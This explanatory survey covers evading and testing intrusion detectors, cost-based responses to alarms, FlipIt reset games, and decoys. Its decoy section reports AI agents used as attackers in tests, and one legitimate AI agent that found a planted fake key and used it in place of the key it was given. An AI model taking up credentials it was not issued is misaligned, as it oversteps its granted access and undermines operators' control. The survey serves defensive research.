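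A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Seven of them worked largely by disrupting the gradients that standard attacks follow. This made the attacks fail and the defences look robust, but input changes that would fool the models still existed. Using better ways to search for those changes, the researchers broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

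Designers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but often not thoroughly enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences, although most of the designers had tried such tests. No single attack worked on all 13, so the researchers had to study each defence and build an attack around its weakest part.

Intrusion detectors are probably harder to evade than image classifiers, because an intruder can't set the inputs freely and may never see the detector's score. Testing a detector with an attack built for a different one doesn't measure how much harder it is to evade.

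### A sound test

A fair test requires first stating what the attacker knows and controls. An attacker with a copy of the model is a useful worst case, but one who sees only public data may be more typical. ProvNinja hid far more attacks with a copy of the model than with public data alone, so results for both cases are worth reporting.

The attacker's actions must also be possible on a real machine, and the attack must still work afterwards. An attacker can usually add events, but can't delete the read that precedes a theft or change a node's features directly. The test should therefore alter the attacker's actions, record the new logs, and build the graph from them. Editing a finished graph takes less work, but the tester then has to show that an attacker could produce the edited version.

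For network detectors, Zhao and Hassan recommend including replayed traffic, in which the attacker disguises malicious traffic as recorded harmless flows. Port numbers, sizes and durations then match normal traffic, so the detector has to rely on which machines communicate and how often.

The tester should gradually increase the attacker's budget *K*, such as the number of added events, and measure

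success rate = flagged attack items hidden with at most *K* additions / attack items flagged beforehand

Items the detector had already missed don't count, because there was nothing to hide. Testing only one small budget can be misleading. On OpTC, VGRNN mostly withstood two covering connections but not 50. ProvFusion's test stopped at 5,000 edges, although hiding the Theia intrusion from Unicorn took 80,000. The attack in ProvFusion's test was unlikely to succeed at any size, but testing a larger budget would have shown whether false alarms kept rising.

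The attack should target the detector's final decision, including any votes and thresholds. For ProvFusion on Cadets, the tester would look for actions that the causal view scores as normal. For MirGuard, the tester would choose connections that move a malicious process towards the nearest cluster centre. An attack on R-CAID might start from a root cause shared with a lot of harmless activity. If a standard attack can't run against a detector, as with Pikachu, the tester has to build one that can before calling the detector robust.

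Finally, the test must report false alarms before and after the attack, with the threshold fixed in advance, because a detector that flags everything can't be evaded but is useless. Euler came close to flagging everything on Campus, where its false positive rate was 100% to three decimal places under Zhao and Hassan's common data preparation.

### The padding experiment

Moon and colleagues measured how extra activity changes the number of alarms. They ran ten copies of the corrected Velox on the Theia 2018 recording and raised an alarm when at least four copies flagged a node. They added 1,000 or 5,000 events to each attack, in five random versions, without changing the thresholds. The program that added the events had access to which processes belonged to the attack and when they were active, but not to any scores.

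With 5,000 events added to each attack, false alarms rose from an average of 36 to 3,447. The recording contains two labelled attacks, so this is about one extra false alarm for every three of the 10,000 added events. An intruder could use this to overwhelm the analysts instead of evading the detector. Padding in a real attack might cause fewer alarms, since a careful intruder would choose events that look normal.

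The experiment therefore shows how much work clumsy padding can create, but not how well Velox resists an attacker who tries to lower its scores. It also doesn't show that Velox still detected the original attack. Suppose Velox missed a malicious process before the padding was added, and the padding then made that process open hundreds of unfamiliar files. Those files would trigger an alarm, and the scoring program would count it as a correct detection, even though the original attack may still look normal to Velox.

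Such an alarm could still lead an analyst to the right process. But the detection score would have risen because the attacker added noise, and it could fall again if the next attacker added less. Moon and colleagues distinguish original nodes from added ones, which reveals the problem but doesn't solve it when an added event involves an original process. With Velox, a tester could check which event gave the process its highest score, and count the detection only if that event was part of the original attack.

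## Acting on alarms that may be wrong

No detector described so far is reliable enough for a defender to fully trust its alarms or the absence of them. The defender still has to decide whether to leave a machine alone, inspect it, block its connections or reset it (reinstall its software from a clean copy). Resetting a machine needlessly takes it out of use, but waiting gives a real intruder more time.

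### When to act

A simple rule compares the harm an action is likely to prevent with what the action costs. If *p* is the probability that the intruder is moving laterally, then

net benefit = *p* × harm prevented − cost of the action

Suppose inspecting a server costs $1,000 and prevents only $20,000 of harm on average, because the analyst may be slow or miss the intruder. Blocking it costs $6,000 in lost work and prevents $45,000 of harm. Resetting it costs $25,000 and prevents $100,000 of harm. The table applies these figures to three probabilities from the earlier forecasting example.

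| Situation | *p* | Inspect | Block | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.17 | **$2,400** | $1,650 | −$8,000 |
| Silence, but the intruder has a quieter method | 0.28 | $4,600 | **$6,600** | $3,000 |
| Alarm | 0.80 | $15,000 | $30,000 | **$55,000** |

With these costs, inspection is worthwhile even without an alarm, blocking is best between 20% and about 35%, and resetting is best above that. A defender who doesn't know about the quieter method would underestimate the probability and only inspect the server when they should block it. *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, thresholds like these are also optimal in a repeated contest with an attacker.

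*CSLE* (2026) trains automated defenders in a game that rewards them for stopping a real intrusion and penalizes them for acting when there is none and for every step that an intrusion continues. A defender that waits for certainty therefore accumulates penalties if an intrusion is under way. Blocking everything suspicious would disrupt the business, so Kim and colleagues cap the number of subnetworks that ADAPTD can block at once.

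### Why a second detector helps less than expected

A second detector would seem to make silence more trustworthy. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. But an attack that fools one may well fool the other:

chance that both miss = chance that A misses × chance that B misses when A does

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, and an attack that fools one fools the other 80% of the time, then 8% of attacks (0.1 × 0.8) get past both. Adding the second detector therefore cuts missed attacks from 10% to 8%, but every false alarm it raises on its own adds to the analysts' work. Acting only when both detectors raise an alarm would reduce false alarms, but it would miss 12% of attacks.

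Even the 1% figure applies only if the intruder doesn't choose the attack with the detectors in mind. An adaptive attacker will look for attacks that both miss. In the experiment with three provenance-based detectors, one carefully ordered set of changes evaded all three together.

Detectors are more likely to fail separately if they use different evidence.

| Evidence | When it can fail | What may still reveal the intruder |
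|---|---|---|
| Host logs | The intruder turns off logging, or works on a router that can't run the monitoring software | Network records collected elsewhere |
| Network records | The intruder follows a route that real users also take | Commands and file names in host logs |
| Decoys | The intruder already knows which machines and accounts are real | Host logs and network records from the real systems |

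Two models that read the same host log both lose their input when an intruder turns that log off. Different kinds of evidence can also share a weak point. If host and network records go to the same central server, an intruder who controls it can alter both. The models using these records may also both have been trained on data that already included the intruder's activity.

### FlipIt: resetting without an alarm

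An organisation can also reset machines on a schedule, whether or not anything looks wrong. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyses this as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a server or a password. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, and each move has a cost. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player learns who was in control only by moving.

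Suppose the defender resets a machine every 10 days and the attacker breaks in every 20 days, each starting at a random point. The chance of a break-in between two resets is 10/20, or one half. A break-in is equally likely at any moment between resets, so when one happens, the attacker keeps control for five days on average. The attacker therefore controls the machine for an average of 2.5 days out of every 10, or a quarter of the time.

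In general, if the defender moves every *D* days and the attacker every *A* days,

attacker's share = *D* / (2*A*) if *D* ≤ *A*, and 1 − *A* / (2*D*) if *D* > *A*

The quarter is an average over possible starting points. With intervals of exactly 10 and 20 days, the attacker always returns at the same point in the defender's cycle, so the attacker's share in a single contest could be anything from almost zero to a half. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest picking a new random starting point from time to time.

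To choose an interval, the defender also needs to know the cost of a reset. Suppose the defender loses $1,000 for each day the attacker has control, a reset costs $2,500, and the attacker still returns every 20 days.

| Days between resets | Attacker's share | Daily loss to the attacker | Daily cost of resets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5% | $125 | $500 | $625 |
| 10 | 25% | $250 | $250 | **$500** |
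| 20 | 50% | $500 | $125 | $625 |
| 40 | 75% | $750 | $63 | $813 |

Ten days is the best interval at this price. If a reset cost only $100, the best interval would be two days, and the attacker's share would fall to 5%. This is why van Dijk and colleagues recommend virtual machines, which an operator can rebuild cheaply from a clean copy.

The attacker can respond to the schedule. Suppose control is also worth $1,000 a day to the attacker and each break-in costs $5,000. The 10-day and 20-day schedules are then a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing only their own schedule. The attacker gains $250 a day from control and spends $250 a day on break-ins, so the attacker makes no profit.

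If the defender instead commits to a reset every nine days, a break-in gives the attacker at most 4.5 days of control on average, which is worth less than the break-in costs. An attacker who knows this should give up, and the defender's total cost then falls to about $278 a day. However, an intelligence service may value access so highly that the defender could not afford to reset often enough to deter it.

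If resets are regular, an attacker who learns when the last one happened can return straight after the next and keep control most of the time. van Dijk and colleagues show that resets at random, exponentially distributed intervals make this knowledge useless. But random resets work less well against an attacker who returns every 20 days regardless. Resets averaging one every 10 days leave that attacker in control about 43% of the time, compared with 25% for regular resets every 10 days. In their experiments, the defender did better by adding a fixed wait after each reset before the random wait.

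*BG-FlipIn* (2025), which extends the game to insiders, notes that the original doesn't allow a player to control only part of the resource, and *PoolFlip* (2025) points out that the game leaves out the surrounding network. Players on fixed schedules also don't use what they learn during the game, so *QFlip* (2019) uses a player that learns when to move.

For APTs, the game's most serious flaw is its assumption that every reset works. Reinstalling the tainted Orion update would have restored the SolarWinds implant, and a stolen password still works after a reinstall. The game also measures time in control, but a spy may need only an hour to copy the files that matter.

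### Choosing where to inspect

FlipIt helps a defender decide when to act, but not where. *Dynamic Information Flow Tracking for Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Moothedath, Sahabandu and colleagues, 2020) models a defender who uses tags to follow suspicious data, much as SLEUTH does. Inspecting every tagged flow would take too many resources, so the defender must choose which ones to inspect, and the attacker plans a route with that choice in mind.

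Several tagged flows move through the graph, and exactly one is malicious. The attacker knows which one, but the defender doesn't. On each turn, the defender inspects one flow or none, and the attacker then moves the malicious flow to a neighbouring node or gives up. If the defender mistakes a harmless flow for the malicious one, the game ends and the attacker wins. The payoffs are

defender: *P*(attacker caught) × reward − *P*(attacker wins) × penalty − cost of inspections

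attacker: *P*(attacker wins) × reward − *P*(attacker caught) × penalty

At equilibrium, the defender inspects a minimum cut, which is the set of nodes that covers every route to the target at the lowest total inspection cost. Suppose every route to a file server passes through either an administrator's computer, which costs 3 to inspect, or a backup server, which costs 2. The routes then spread out over four other machines that cost 2 each. The defender inspects the first two nodes, for a total of 5, because inspecting the other four would cost 8.

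The defender inspects each node in the cut with the same probability, because the attacker would otherwise take the less guarded route. If *W* flows are tagged at a time and the cut has *r* nodes, this probability is 1 divided by the smaller of *W* and *r*. This result assumes that the benefit of catching the attacker far outweighs the burden of an inspection.

Moothedath and colleagues applied the method to a DARPA recording of a data theft, with 299 nodes and 13 possible attack routes. Every route passed through at least one of two nodes: sudo, a program that grants administrator rights, and a database file. With three flows at a time, the defender should inspect each of these two nodes with probability 0.5. If an inspection misses a malicious flow 20% of the time, the defender catches the attacker 40% of the time (0.5 × 0.8).

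The researchers also compared the game with hand-written rules on the route the attacker actually took, this time assuming a single flow that was always inspected at the selected nodes. The rules selected three nodes and the game selected one. If misses are independent, three inspections catch 99.2% of attacks and one catches 80%, but the rules lose much of this advantage if the same blind spot affects all three inspections. The three inspections also add about 33 times as much overhead as the one, because one of the nodes is very busy. The rules did better when inspection overhead was low, and the game did better when it was high.

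The recommendation depends on how complete the graph is, since a route missing from it may bypass the cut. The defender also needs to know the error rates, and the model assumes there is an attack. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) studies a related game in which the attacker advances while the defender is inactive and the defender intervenes at random. It compares attackers with different amounts of knowledge, including one who knows the defender's strategy perfectly.

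### Decoys

Decoys are fake machines, files or passwords that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. If real users never touch them, every alarm is correct, however rare attacks are. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has run trials with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that decoys can reveal new threats and hidden intruders, but that their benefit is not always easy to measure. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* warns of a false sense of security, since untouched decoys don't show that a network is free of intruders.

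*The Moonraker Study* (2020), a controlled experiment with human participants, found that deception on individual machines stopped them from completing a particular data theft. In *Perry* (2025), Singer, Saquib and colleagues ran scripted attackers against emulated networks of 20 to 50 machines. The table shows the average share of its goals that one of these attackers achieved over three trials. In the last column, the defender also monitored programs' requests to the operating system, which made contact with decoys easier to detect.

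| Network | No decoys | Decoys | Decoys with close monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled on Equifax | 100% | 86% | 3% |
| Modelled on Colonial Pipeline | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Office building | 66% | 66% | 6% |
| Single open network | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Chain of machines | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Decoys alone did little because the attacker had time to try every route. Defences that reacted to contact with a decoy, for instance by restoring the machine the contact came from, could remove the attacker. On the Equifax network, one set of decoys delayed an ordinary attacker by 49% but one who knew the network by only 2.5%.

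Decoys may also distract AI agents. In Singer and colleagues' tests, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent about 90% of its commands on them. It stole data in two of ten trials without decoys and in none with them. That difference is too small to show that decoys prevented theft, and the model is now old. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an AI attacker correctly identified decoy machines in 97% of cases when its instructions listed the telltale signs, compared with 19% when they didn't. However, *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites agents that kept acting on traps they said they had recognised.

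In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) separated the effect of a decoy from that of fixing the underlying weakness. A small language model attacked a mock data service that leaked a real access key, in 20 sessions for each defence.

| Defence | Sessions with data stolen | Sessions with attacker blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
| Leak closed | 0 | 0 |
| Leak replaced with a fake key | 0 | 19 |

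Closing the leak produced all the prevention the test could measure, and the fake key added a way to detect attacks. Where the decoys were placed also mattered. In two earlier sessions with decoys beside the real leak, another model ignored the decoys, took the real key and stole the data.

### Automatic containment

An alarm from a decoy can trigger a block without waiting for a person. In Ghifiardi's cloud test, the system first refused an attacker's request for data 303 milliseconds after the attacker logged in to a decoy. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. The test was a single run with little normal traffic, so it shows that fast, narrow blocking is possible but not how often it would go wrong in a company.

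In another test, however, a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key found the fake one, used it instead, and lost access. The assumption that harmless users never touch decoys is therefore weaker in a company that gives AI agents access to its systems. Blocking by network address can also cut off every user who shares that address.

Ordinary detectors would cause far more false blocks. In the earlier example with a million processes, automatic blocking would stop about 1,000 harmless ones to catch ten malicious ones. The harm depends on how long each action lasts. With 100 false alarms a day, the company would lose 25 machine-hours a day if each alarm blocked one machine for 15 minutes, as in Ghifiardi's system, and 400 if each led to a four-hour reinstallation.

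An intruder might also forge alarms to make the defender block an important server. Ghifiardi's system accepted alarms only from a verified sensor and rejected any that were repeated or more than 30 seconds old. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* describes a system that, instead of blocking a confirmed attacker, sends the attacker's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, so that any attack that works affects only the copy.

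### Human review

A person can ask an administrator whether an odd login was planned, which a detector usually can't. Such a check is most useful before drastic actions, such as ADAPTD's reinstallation of every computer. All ten managers Dong and colleagues interviewed considered provenance-based tools more effective than conventional ones, which leave analysts to connect isolated alarms themselves.

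But the labour is expensive. Most of the managers saw operating costs, including the work of checking alarms and investigating attacks, as the main obstacle to adopting these tools. Dong and colleagues also found that some systems reduce the number of alarms but give analysts much more data to read for each one. Fewer alarms can therefore take longer to check. For example, checking 100 alarms at half an hour each takes 50 hours, compared with about 33 hours for 1,000 alarms at two minutes each.

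Review can also come too late. In the attack on the internet provider, the intruder reached subscriber records within minutes, so an analyst who took half an hour to approve a block would not have stopped it. A company can instead approve short, reversible blocks in advance and have a person decide whether to extend them, lift them or reset the machine. This requires someone to be on duty at all hours, because a 15-minute block that nobody follows up may delay the intruder by only 15 minutes.
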